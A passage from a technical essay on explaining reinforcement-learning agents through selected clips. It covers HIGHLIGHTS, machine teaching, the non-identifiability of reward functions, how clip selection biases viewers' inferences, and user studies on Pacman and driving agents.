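This formula favours differences in skill over differences in goals. Suppose the Leader reaches an open lane that both agents value at 0.9, while the Disagreer gets stuck behind a lorry, a position both value at 0.2. The ratings are 1.8 and 0.4, so the importance is 1.4. Now suppose the agents have opposite priorities, and each ends up somewhere that it values at 0.9 and the other values at 0.2. Both end states are rated 1.1, so the importance is 0 and the clip falls to the bottom of the ranking.

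Amitai and Amir note that a disagreement scores highly when both agents rate one outcome as good and the other as poor. But part of their motivation was that agents often differ in their priorities without either being better, as with a cautious self-driving car and a faster one. A disagreement in which each car reaches the outcome it rates higher would reveal most about those priorities, yet the formula ranks it last. They tried other ways of scoring disagreements but used this one for the summaries in their user studies.

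### Clips that would teach an ideal learner

A developer who uses machine teaching begins with an assumption about how the viewer learns and then searches for the clips that would teach such a learner best. Lage and colleagues write the problem as

max_T ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*) subject to |T| = k

T is a summary made up of k states and the actions taken in them, and M is the assumed way of learning. π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a learner would reconstruct from T, π\* is the agent's actual policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

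If M is inverse reinforcement learning, the learner works out the agent's reward function from the clips and then predicts what the agent will do to earn reward. Sandy Huang and co-workers used this version, which is meant to convey the agent's goals. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, Huang's method picks the examples that make people most likely to infer the correct reward function.

The mathematics usually treats reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its lane changes. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights. Every choice that the agent makes limits what these can be:

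w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

In this constraint, w is the list of weights, a is the action the agent took in state s, and a′ is an action it could have taken instead. μ(s, a) lists the expected total of each feature if the agent takes a and then follows its policy, with later amounts discounted as in a Q-value. μ(s, a′) lists these totals for a′. The dot means multiplying each weight by the difference between the two totals for its feature, then adding up the results. Since w · μ(s, a) is the Q-value of a, the constraint requires the chosen action to be worth at least as much as the alternative.

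Suppose a viewer is trying to decide whether a simulated car has weights of (8, 5), where speed counts for more than lane changes, or (5, 8), where lane changes count for more. Septon and colleagues gave the weights (8, 5) to a car they called "Fast and Furious", along with a reward of 1 for driving in the right-most lane, which is left out here. In clip A, the car takes an action with expected totals of (3, 1) instead of one with (1, 2). It gains two units of speed and gives up one lane change, a difference of (2, −1). The weighted difference is 8 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 11 under (8, 5) and 5 × 2 − 8 × 1 = 2 under (5, 8). Neither result is negative, so clip A fits both sets of weights.

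In clip B, the car prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2). This time it gives up a lane change for only one unit of speed, a difference of (1, −1). The weights (8, 5) give 8 − 5 = 3, but the weights (5, 8) give 5 − 8 = −3. A car with the weights (5, 8) would have preferred (1, 2), so clip B rules out those weights.

HIGHLIGHTS would instead show clip A. If these were the only actions available, a car with the weights (8, 5) would have 11 at stake in clip A and only 3 in clip B. However, only the close decision in clip B reveals the car's priorities.

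*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) introduced Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of clips that narrows the possible reward functions to those under which the agent's whole policy is optimal. These reward functions form the policy's "behavioural equivalence class". To define the class, SCOT computes the best policy for the true reward function and derives the constraints that follow from preferring that policy's actions to the alternatives.

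Many of the constraints are redundant. Clip B shows that speed must have at least as much weight as lane changes, and clip A shows only that it must have at least half as much. If no weight can be negative, the constraint from clip B implies the one from clip A, so SCOT drops clip A's. The algorithm then generates candidate clips and notes which of the remaining constraints each one covers. It repeatedly picks the clip that covers the most constraints not yet covered, until it has covered them all.

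Picking clips one by one can produce a larger set than necessary. Brown and Niekum prove that, if the demonstrations contain no errors, SCOT solves the teaching problem to within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, of the best solution. The clips also narrow the weights only to the equivalence class. Weights of (16, 10) always lead to the same choices as (8, 5), so no clip SCOT picks will distinguish them.

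Machine teaching makes strong assumptions about both the viewer and the agent. Clip A shows the car accelerating, which gives the viewer a rough idea of the (3, 1) but doesn't show her the (1, 2). To use the constraint, she has to know what else the car could have done and what would have happened if it had. An algorithm can calculate this from a model of the environment, but someone who has just learned the rules of a driving simulator may not be able to.

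SCOT also needs to know the reward function it will teach, and it takes its demonstrations from the best policy for that function. This caused no problem in Lage and colleagues' test on a small grid, because they had computed the agent's policy directly from the rewards. But the CoinRun agent's developers would naturally give SCOT the reward for collecting coins, and the resulting clips would show an ideal coin collector that turns back for a coin it has passed. A viewer could draw the right conclusion from these clips and still be wrong about the actual agent. Machine teaching can therefore convey an agent's reason only if someone has already identified it.

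Lage and colleagues developed a second version of machine teaching, based on imitation, for viewers who predict by similarity without thinking about rewards. Their algorithm adds one state at a time to the summary, always choosing the one that would most reduce an imitation learner's mistakes about the states it hasn't seen. This version conveys only what the agent will do.

Lage and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated learners in the grid, a small Pacman game and a simulator of HIV treatment. Learners generally reconstructed the policy best from summaries designed for their own way of learning, though in Pacman, learners that inferred rewards did about as well with the summaries for imitators. Learners that inferred rewards were more accurate than imitators in the grid, but less accurate in Pacman and the HIV simulator. Some summaries also included clips chosen at random, because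 Lage and colleagues fixed the number of clips in advance and SCOT sometimes needed fewer.

Amir and colleagues suggested that a developer who doesn't know how viewers will generalise could look for clips that work reasonably well for several kinds of learner. They also suggested testing viewers with simple summaries to find out how they generalise before choosing the remaining clips.

### Clips for one particular viewer

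Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, objected that existing methods prepare "one-size-fits-all" summaries for a general audience. Their alternative, Personalized Policy Summarization, borrows from research on teaching. The program asks the user a series of questions to find out what she believes about the agent, then puts together a summary that can concentrate on what she has got wrong. It tries to improve her understanding of the agent's behaviour, which need not include why the agent behaves that way.

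A method by Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein does aim at the agent's reward function. It appears in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). The method treats the viewer as someone who understands the environment, doesn't know what the agent is rewarded for, and has a belief about it that she updates by the rules of probability. It gives each action a the score

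P(a | s, R\*) / average of P(a | s, R̃)

where R\* is the true reward function and the average runs over the reward functions R̃ that the viewer considers possible. If the true reward makes an action 90% likely and the viewer's belief makes it 30% likely, the score is 3. If she already expects the action with 90% probability, the score is only 1. The method therefore favours actions that the true reward explains better than the viewer's current belief does. It plans a whole series of clips for the highest total score, because each clip changes what she believes when the next one begins.

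Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein note that earlier methods of this kind could teach the true reward function only if it was on a list of candidates fixed in advance, and that longer lists took more computation. Their method can work with any reward function. They report better results than the baselines in simulation, and illustrate the method with a small grid with three goals of different value. They have tested it only on simulated viewers so far, and leave studies with people to future work.

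### Clips that viewers choose

A viewer with a specific question may learn more by choosing the clips herself. In 2019, Amir and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. She could state a preference and leave the details to the system, for example by asking for the riskiest situations that a search-and-rescue robot might face. Or she could describe a particular rescue and ask what the robot would do. ASQ-IT puts direct queries into practice by letting users request clips in which a car starts in one lane and ends in another. Sequeira and Gervasio extract routes from minima to maxima, but a user could similarly supply her own start and end states.

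Queries let a viewer test a suspicion. Someone who suspects that the CoinRun agent might be heading for the wall can ask for levels where the coin lies elsewhere, which none of the importance or frequency rules specifically selects for. But if every recorded level has the coin at the end, a search through the recordings won't find any, and she needs a tool that can create new situations. Saulières describes one approach that generates states in which the agent places a high value on a given action, so that a user can check whether the action makes sense there. Another runs the policy from selected states to show how the agent would behave if the situations it meets changed between training and testing.

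Amir and colleagues developed automatic summaries partly because the query tools of the time demanded considerable knowledge and effort from users. They warned that exploring an agent's behaviour can be tedious, and wanted users to be able to ask questions in their own terms without setting technical parameters. A viewer also has to think of the right question, and won't ask to see what the agent does when the coin is moved unless it has occurred to them that the agent might not be seeking the coin.

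A viewer who writes a query knows why she is seeing the result, but a viewer shown pre-selected clips may not know why they were chosen. Amir and Amir gave their participants a tutorial on Pacman and a quiz on the rules, but in describing the procedure, they don't mention explaining how the clips were picked. Each participant watched summaries from three different selection methods. A clip of Pacman beside a ghost could have been chosen because he was often beside ghosts or because the moment was unusually dangerous, and the two reasons support different conclusions about him. Amir and Amir recommended that future summaries tell users how likely each situation is, so that they don't give a single event too much or too little weight. Amir and colleagues later suggested explaining to people how to interpret the behaviour in a summary.

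## Whether the examples can settle the reason

A sceptic can argue that selected clips never justify a conclusion about an agent's reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any set of actions fits more than one reason.
2. Clips show viewers nothing except situations and actions.
3. A summary contains only a few of the agent's actions, and these are not a fair sample, because a person or a program has picked them.
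4. Therefore, the clips alone give viewers no grounds for preferring one reason to its rivals.

If this argument is sound, a viewer who correctly answers "power pills" after five clips was only lucky. But one can accept all three premises and still think clips can help, because viewers also have knowledge of their own and some ways of picking clips add information.

### One policy, many rewards

The best support for the claim that actions always fit more than one reason comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with the easiest case for the observer, in which the agent acts optimally and the observer knows what it does in every state, which no set of clips could show. Even then, many reward functions would make the agent's policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one that makes the observed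 policy stand out most from worse policies. This heuristic gives a usable answer, but it isn't guaranteed to find the agent's actual reward function.

Some of the ambiguity is trivial. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no behaviour rules out a constant reward, because every behaviour is optimal when the reward is the same everywhere. The units of reward are also arbitrary, as with the simulated car's weights, and so is the zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

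Other ambiguities concern the agent's goal. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a small maze that takes the shortest route to a square x from wherever it starts. The agent would behave this way in the maze if only x were rewarding, which is the obvious explanation. It would behave the same way if another square, y, were also rewarding, but less so than x, and the agent passed through y whenever one of the shortest routes to x did.

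Two reward functions can also lead to identical behaviour while seeming to describe different motives. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that make no difference to what an observer sees. One of these is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s, with 0 for any state where the game ends, and adjusts the reward for each step by the change in that number:

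R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s′ is the state that the step leads to. Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, the game ends at C, and γ is 0.9. Under R₁, the agent gets 10 for reaching C and nothing for any other step. Let Φ be 5 at B and 0 at A and C. Under R₂, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the step from B to C earns 10 − 5 = 5, and a step back from B to A earns −5. Walking straight from A to C is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R₁ and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under R₂. Stepping from A to B and back is worth 0 under R₁ and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 under R₂. An optimal agent would behave the same way under both, in this corridor and in any other layout with the same discount factor, even though R₂ seems to describe an agent that wants to make progress and R₁ one that only wants to arrive.

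An agent that sometimes makes worse moves reveals more, if its mistakes follow a pattern. Many models assume that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's Q-value and α measures how consistently the agent prefers better actions. If α is 1 and the agent goes left 73% of the time and right 27%, the Q-value of left must be about 1 higher than that of right, because ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent's choices have some randomness built in, an observer can recover its reward function, up to a constant, by seeing it act on the same rewards under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. But the observer needs a good estimate of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and five clips may not show any state twice.

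The observer also has to know how far ahead the agent looks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a toy problem with two agents whose discount factors are unknown. For every pair of discount factors, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced the behaviour of both agents. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

It is especially hard to tell how an agent values things it avoids. Skalse and colleagues show that watching an optimal agent reveals almost nothing about the rewards in states it never visits, only that going there can't be better than what the agent does instead. If an agent always walks round a patch of lava, the lava may carry a huge penalty, or the way through it may just be slightly less rewarding than the way round.

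### Goals, mistakes and temptations

So far, the agent has known its environment and planned well. If it can also be mistaken or give in to temptation, the same behaviour fits even more goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a walker in a small area with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. He sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, but turns off on the way and eats at the further donut branch. Neither a plan to get donuts nor a plan to eat at the cafe explains this route, because the other donut branch was closer and he didn't continue to the cafe.

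One explanation is temptation, which Evans and colleagues model with hyperbolic discounting. This divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and the walker values donuts at 10 and the cafe at 18. At the start, the donut branches are 3 and 4 steps away, so they count for 10/4 = 2.5 and 10/5 = 2. The cafe is 6 steps away and counts for 18/7, or about 2.6, so he heads there. Later, he is 1 step from the further branch and 3 from the cafe. Donuts now count for 10/2 = 5 and the cafe for 18/4 = 4.5, so he stops for donuts.

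But the walker may not have known about the closer branch, or he may like the further one better. Evans and colleagues showed the route to 31 people, told them nothing about his preferences or knowledge, and asked them to explain what he did. One participant wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location", another that he "might also enjoy the second donut shop more than the first", and a third that "the temptation was too much to fight". Another 40 people saw a walker take a longer route to the cafe on a map where the noodle shop was closed. Some of them thought he had set out for noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

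Extra information changed which explanations people favoured. In another experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested he liked the cafe. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which he gave in to temptation or took the longer route to avoid it.

A last group of 50 people saw three trips, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe, and had to say which place the walker preferred. Of these, 27 (54%) named the cafe, close to the 59% probability that the researchers' computer model gave it. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't simply count choices, which seems right, since the walker had chosen the cafe less often. But people who had seen identical evidence disagreed about the goal. The experiment can't show who was right, because the researchers used people's judgements as the standard for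 their model.

These problems also arise with artificial agents. If Sequeira and Gervasio's frog with poor vision jumps into the river, a viewer may conclude that it doesn't mind drowning, although it may have misjudged where the log was.

### Every goal fits some way of planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves an extreme form of this ambiguity. The paper is about inferring what people want, but its proof applies to any agent. It uses the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that a planner p gives p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. A Pacman who eats every power pill may love power pills and plan well, or he may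 hate them and plan so badly that he always eats them. Watching him in more mazes won't show which is true, since his planning could be just as bad in every maze.

The second explanation is absurd, and the natural reply is that viewers should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

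- The agent wants nothing, and its planner is just a list of what it does in each state.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does in each state, and it takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent loses reward for doing exactly what it does in each state, and it seeks out the largest immediate loss.

Any explanation of the agent's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and these three explanations contain hardly any more. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so preferring simpler explanations can't distinguish a Pacman that loves power pills from one that hates them.

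The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could devise a strange language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones because human biases are intricate. This may not be true of a small game-playing program, but even then the sensible explanation would at best be about as simple as the absurd ones.

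### What viewers already know

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to human observers too, so they infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone.

This gives a good reply to the sceptic, because viewers have more than the clips to go on. Someone who watches Pacman and knows that training favours high scores has reason to think he has some skill at getting what he wants. The rules of the game also limit the goals he could plausibly have. Clips show only situations and actions, but a viewer who knows the rules can often see what else the agent could have done. If Pacman leaves a row of pills to chase a blue ghost, she can tell that he gave up the pills. This limits the priorities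 he could have, like the constraint on reward weights used in machine teaching.

However, people formed these assumptions by living among other people, and their assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When viewers agree about an artificial agent, they may all be making the same mistake. The CoinRun developers knew the rules, the reward function and the training method, yet the natural assumption that their agent was pursuing the coin was wrong. To be useful, background knowledge has to cover how trained agents go wrong as well as how they succeed.

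### Watching the agent somewhere else

An observer can tell some rival goals apart by changing the agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh do this by moving the walls of the maze. In one new layout, the agent's behaviour shows that y is rewarding after all. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent collects its reward at every step once it arrives, the seven extra steps multiply the value of going to x by 0.9⁷, so y must be worth at least 48% as much as x.

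Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs very few experiments. She pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. Half the states drop out in each round, so with 100 states, seven rounds are enough to find the one with the highest reward. She finds the one with the lowest reward in the same way. Then, in each of the other states, she offers the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. She adjusts the odds until the agent switches its choice, which tells her where that state's reward lies between the two extremes.

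Few experimenters have that much control. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 10 × 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the most accurate method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 in its reward estimate for at least one square.

Even with more environments, watching experts leaves one degree of freedom in the reward function undetermined, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every new maze. This is a more serious problem for trained agents, which are most likely to fail in unfamiliar environments. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, for example, it did nothing coherent. A clip from an altered environment can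 therefore help identify the agent's goal only if the agent still behaves competently there.

### Differences that don't matter to the viewer

Viewers don't always need to choose between rival reward functions. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for when the ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be what an observer would see if the reward function were R, and let g(R) be the answer to the question she is asking. If R\* is the agent's true reward function, the ambiguity does no harm as long as

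f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*)

Every reward function that fits her observations gives the same answer to her question. Someone who wants to know whether the agent in the corridor will walk to C therefore doesn't have to decide between R₁ and R₂. It is even doubtful whether the two functions describe different reasons. If a reason has to be something without which the agent would have acted differently, two reward functions that lead to the same actions in every layout describe the same reason.

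Whether examples can settle the reason may depend on the environment. Suppose an agent can get apples and shields only by pulling a lever, which gives an apple half the time and a shield half the time. A pull is worth 5 on average whether the agent values apples at 10 and shields at nothing, or the reverse. Clips of the agent pulling the lever therefore fit both priorities equally well, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether it will pull. But if somebody alters the lever to give only apples, a pull is worth 10 to an agent that values apples and nothing to one that values shields.

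Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may assign it any value. People often ask about an agent's reason because they want to know what it would do if conditions changed, and for them it matters whether the agent wants apples or shields.

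### Three clips of an agent near lava

These problems arise no matter who picked the clips. To see what selection adds, suppose an agent crosses a landscape with patches of lava. An agent that avoids lava keeps clear of it in 90% of episodes, while one that is indifferent to lava keeps clear in 50%, because its route often lies elsewhere. A viewer who thinks the agent is equally likely to be either kind watches three clips, and the agent keeps clear of the lava in all of them.

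If someone drew the clips at random, the probability of this result is 0.9³ = 0.729 for the agent that avoids lava and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the indifferent one. The viewer should then be about 85% confident that the agent avoids lava, since 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85.

Now suppose a developer recorded twenty episodes and picked three because they show the agent keeping clear of the lava. Twenty episodes are practically certain to include at least three like this if the agent avoids lava, and 99.98% likely to do so if the agent is indifferent. The clips are almost equally probable either way, so the viewer's confidence should stay at 50%.

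Selection can also strengthen the evidence. If the developer's rule is to show any episode in which the agent touches lava before showing any others, three clips without lava contact mean that the agent never touched lava in all twenty episodes. The probability of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for the agent that avoids lava, and about one in a million for the indifferent one.

| How the developer picked the three clips | Probability of three clear clips if the agent avoids lava | Probability if it is indifferent | Confidence that it avoids lava |
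|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.9% | 12.5% | 85% |
| From twenty episodes, because the agent keeps clear in them | almost 100% | 99.98% | 50% |
| From twenty episodes, showing any contact with lava first | 12.2% | 0.0001% | over 99.99% |

The viewer sees the same three clips whichever rule the developer used to choose them, so she can't know how much they support her conclusion unless she knows the rule. If she thinks the developer was equally likely to have drawn the clips at random or picked them for being clear, she should be about 61% confident in her conclusion.

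A sentence of text can be better evidence than the clips. The developer might truthfully tell her that the agent kept clear of the lava in 18 of the 20 episodes. That record is about 1,570 times as probable for an agent that avoids lava as for an indifferent one, so it would hardly matter which three episodes she watched.

A rule based on the agent's values, such as HIGHLIGHTS, has a different effect. If the agent were indifferent to lava, HIGHLIGHTS would not favour moments near it unless something else was at stake there. A viewer who knows this can learn something about the agent from seeing lava in most of the clips. Someone who takes the clips for a random sample may conclude only that the environment contains a lot of lava.

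### When the selector is a teacher

Good teachers also select examples, which counts against the sceptic's third premise, that selection is a defect. In 2014, Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths published a mathematical model of how people teach and learn from examples. In the model, the teacher favours examples that will lead the learner to the truth, and the learner knows this and considers which other examples the teacher could have picked. In one of their experiments, people who had to teach the position and size of a rectangle by marking points tended to mark opposite corners, which fix both.

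Suppose a viewer knows that a Pacman player either cares only about power pills or cares equally about power pills and ghosts, in which case he goes for each half the time. She considers both equally likely, then sees a clip of him going for a power pill. If someone drew the clip at random, a player who cares only about pills is twice as likely to produce it, so she should be 67% confident that he cares only about pills.

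The viewer can conclude more if a teacher picked the clip. A teacher who wanted to teach that the player cares about both pills and ghosts would have done better to show him chasing a ghost, because that would rule out "only pills". In a simple version of the model, the teacher picks each available clip with a probability proportional to how strongly a naive learner would believe the truth after seeing it. If the player cares about both, that belief would be 1/3 after a pill clip and 1 after a ghost clip, so the teacher would show the pill clip a quarter of the time. If he cares only about pills, the teacher can only show a pill clip. The pill clip is therefore four times as probable if he cares only about pills, so the viewer should be 80% confident that he does.

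The same reasoning misleads her if she is wrong to assume that the developer is teaching. Suppose the developer only ever shows clips of power pills. Both players would then produce the clip she saw, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If she assumes a teacher, she reaches 80%, which is further from 50% than the 67% she would reach by assuming a random draw.

In a related 2016 study, Mark Ho and co-workers found that people who were deliberately showing someone else how to do a task acted differently from people who were just doing it, and that inverse reinforcement learning programs learned more from the people who were showing. Agents in policy summaries are normally just doing their task, so any teaching has to come from whoever picked the clips.

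Machine teaching provides such a teacher. The method by Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, plans each series of clips based on what the viewer currently believes. However, the viewer in their model assumes that every clip shows the ordinary behaviour of an agent that tends to choose better actions. She therefore benefits from well-chosen clips but infers nothing from the fact that someone chose them.

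HIGHLIGHTS selects moments with a lot at stake, so it is not a teacher in this sense. It could easily leave out the everyday pill-eating of Septon's equal-weights Pacman player, which concentrated on normal pills. A viewer who assumes a teacher chose the clips would then take the absence of normal pills as evidence that the player doesn't value them.

### People who overlook the missing evidence

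Viewers could avoid these errors by asking how someone picked the clips, but experiments in economics suggest that many people don't take selection into account. In experiments that the economist Benjamin Enke reported in 2020, participants had to estimate an average but saw only a biased selection of the numbers. A substantial share averaged the numbers on the screen, as if there were no others. Further tests suggested that for many of them, the missing numbers didn't come to mind, and this error was more common when the problem was more complex.

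Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found something similar in 2021, in experiments where one person could choose whether to reveal a piece of information to another. People with bad news often withheld it, and the people they withheld it from weren't suspicious enough of their silence.

These participants were working with numbers, and people who watch an agent play may behave differently. Shafto's learners also show that people can take selection into account when they know that a teacher chose the examples. But most viewers of policy summaries know less than participants in either kind of experiment, because nobody has told them how the clips were chosen. In the lava example, a viewer who doesn't consider selection will be 85% confident after three hand-picked clips, when she should be 50% confident. More clips from the same source increase her error. After six, she will be about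 97% confident, although an indifferent agent would almost certainly have produced six clear episodes out of twenty as well.

### When the inference is warranted

Clips alone can't support one explanation of an agent's behaviour over another, because that always requires some assumptions about the agent. A viewer can still draw a valid inference if her assumptions are sound and the clips are suitable.

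She needs a limited list of possible reasons that includes the true one, and good grounds for leaving out the rest. She also needs to know roughly how the agent would behave for each reason on the list. The figures of 90% and 50% in the lava example are estimates of this kind. If the lava lay far from the usual routes, an indifferent agent might also keep clear in 90% of episodes, and then even randomly drawn clips would provide no evidence. Her estimates also have to allow for what the agent can perceive and how well it plans. An agent that doesn't recognise lava will walk into it whether or not touching it is penalised.

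At least some of the clips have to show situations in which the possible reasons lead to different actions. For example, a detour around lava is better evidence that the agent is trying to avoid it than an episode in which the shortest route happened to miss the lava.

The viewer also has to know how the clips were chosen, or have good reason to think that the selection didn't favour one answer. Clips chosen by a teacher, or by a rule that puts failures first, can be more informative than random ones, but only if the viewer knows they were chosen that way.

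Three random clips may justify her in concluding that the agent probably avoids lava in similar landscapes. They don't show whether it would cross lava for a large enough reward, or whether it would avoid other hazards.

A developer can give the viewer much of what they need by stating, in a few lines next to the clips, how many episodes there were, how the clips were picked and how often the agent behaved as they show. Ensuring that the viewer considers the true reason is harder. Before anyone moved the coin in CoinRun, few people would have thought of the possibility that the agent just keeps moving right.

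## Experiments that asked people what the agent was after

To show whether people draw valid inferences from clips, an experiment must ask them for the agent's reason and mark their answers. Very few experiments have done this. The survey by Saulières covers many explanation methods, but researchers who devise such methods often don't test them on people. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 62 articles, 97% of which stressed that explanations meet a user need, while 41% reported no user test. Researchers who do test policy summaries often ask people which of two agents plays better or what an agent will do next, and people can answer both questions without any view about the agent's reasons.

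Two experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, showed people clips of trained agents and asked about the agents' goals or priorities. Related experiments on medical advice and on figures moving through mazes help interpret the results.

### Four cars and three Pacman players

Septon and colleagues ran their Pacman study alongside one about simulated cars on a four-lane motorway. The cars could earn rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and moving to the right-most lane, and a crash cost them 3 points and ended the drive. There were four cars with different rewards:

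| Car | Speeding up | Changing lanes | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The researchers recruited 164 people for each study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them at random into four groups. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, which left 127 participants in the cars study and 159 in the Pacman study.

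Two of the four groups watched video clips, eight for each car or five for each Pacman player. One group saw clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments when a lot depends on the agent's choice, and the other saw clips drawn at random from the recordings. The remaining two groups saw still pictures taken from the middle of clips chosen in the same two ways. Each picture came with a bar chart of the rewards the agent expected.

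Participants compared the agent's possible priorities in pairs, such as high speed and driving in the right lane. For each pair, they said which ranked higher for the agent, or that the two ranked equally, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A participant's score was the share of comparisons they got right.

### What the bars show

The bar charts rely on a technique called reward decomposition. An ordinary agent learns one Q-value for each action, which lumps together everything it expects to gain. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each source of reward, such as normal pills or blue ghosts, and adds them up when it chooses an action:

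Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here, c is a source of reward, and Q_c(s, a) is the reward expected from that source alone. In the Pacman players, the neural network processes the screen in layers shared by all the sources, then has separate layers for each source.

Other researchers had developed this design to speed up learning. Septon and colleagues checked that it did not reduce performance in the driving simulator, where a car with separate Q-values earned an average reward of 39, compared with 38 for an ordinary one. The agent chooses its actions by the sum of these Q-values, so the bars show the quantities that actually determine each choice.

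A clip of Pacman turning right at the imaginary junction from the start looks the same whatever he values, but the bars look very different. For the player that prefers power pills, the bar is 4.5 for the pill and about 0.16 for the ghost. For the player that prefers ghosts, it is 0.45 for the pill and 162 for the ghost.

In the Pacman study, the chart covered only the action the player chose. In the car study, it covered all five available actions, with a value for each of the three sources of reward, so participants had up to 15 values to compare in each picture.

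### What participants got right

In both studies, the groups with bars identified priorities significantly more often than the groups with videos. The HIGHLIGHTS videos led to better answers than the random ones in the Pacman study (p = 0.002), but the two did not differ significantly in the car study. Among participants who had bars, how the pictures were chosen made no significant difference overall.

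These averages include some easy questions. Septon and colleagues also gave separate results for two agents whose priorities were close together, the Fast and Furious car and the Pacman player that preferred blue ghosts. The table shows how often each group identified these priorities correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| What participants saw | Fast and Furious | Pacman player that preferred ghosts |
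|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% (3–33%) | 12% (0–23%) |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% (10–42%) | 30% (20–50%) |
| Random stills with bars | 44% (34–54%) | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars | 55% (41–69%) | 31% (17–46%) |

The table omits the interval for the 20% because the paper gives the same one as for the 31%, apparently by mistake.

The paper doesn't say exactly what the figures for Fast and Furious count. They seem to cover only the question of whether the car gave more weight to speed or lane changes, but they could be averages over all the questions about that car. In either case, someone who picked one of the three answers at random would be right a third of the time. Guessing would score less only if a participant had to answer every question about the car correctly to count as a success.

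People who watched videos of Fast and Furious probably did no better than chance, which was one third. The HIGHLIGHTS group scored 26%, and its confidence interval includes one third. Participants who saw bars as well as HIGHLIGHTS pictures did clearly better than chance, but almost half of their answers were still wrong.

The result for random clips of the Pacman player that preferred ghosts is stranger. Only 12% of these participants were right, whereas about a third would have been right by guessing. Something seems to have drawn them towards a wrong answer, but the paper doesn't report which wrong answers they gave.

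One possible explanation is that viewers mistook a means for the goal. Pacman has to eat a power pill before he can eat any ghosts, so clips of a player that hunts ghosts will often show him going for power pills, and some will end before he catches anything. The questionnaire printed with the paper compares ghosts only with power pills, so a viewer who thought the pills were his goal would have got this question wrong. Viewers may have made a similar mistake with the car, because a fast driver in traffic has to change lanes to overtake, and it is easier to see a car change lanes than to see it speed up.

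Participants were right about this Pacman player only 31% of the time, even with both HIGHLIGHTS pictures and bars. Septon and colleagues point out that the player's Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills were close, so their bars would have been similar in height.

These two agents are a small part of the evidence. The researchers picked them out of seven as cases where HIGHLIGHTS seemed to help, and reported no significance tests for them.

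### How far the comparison can be trusted

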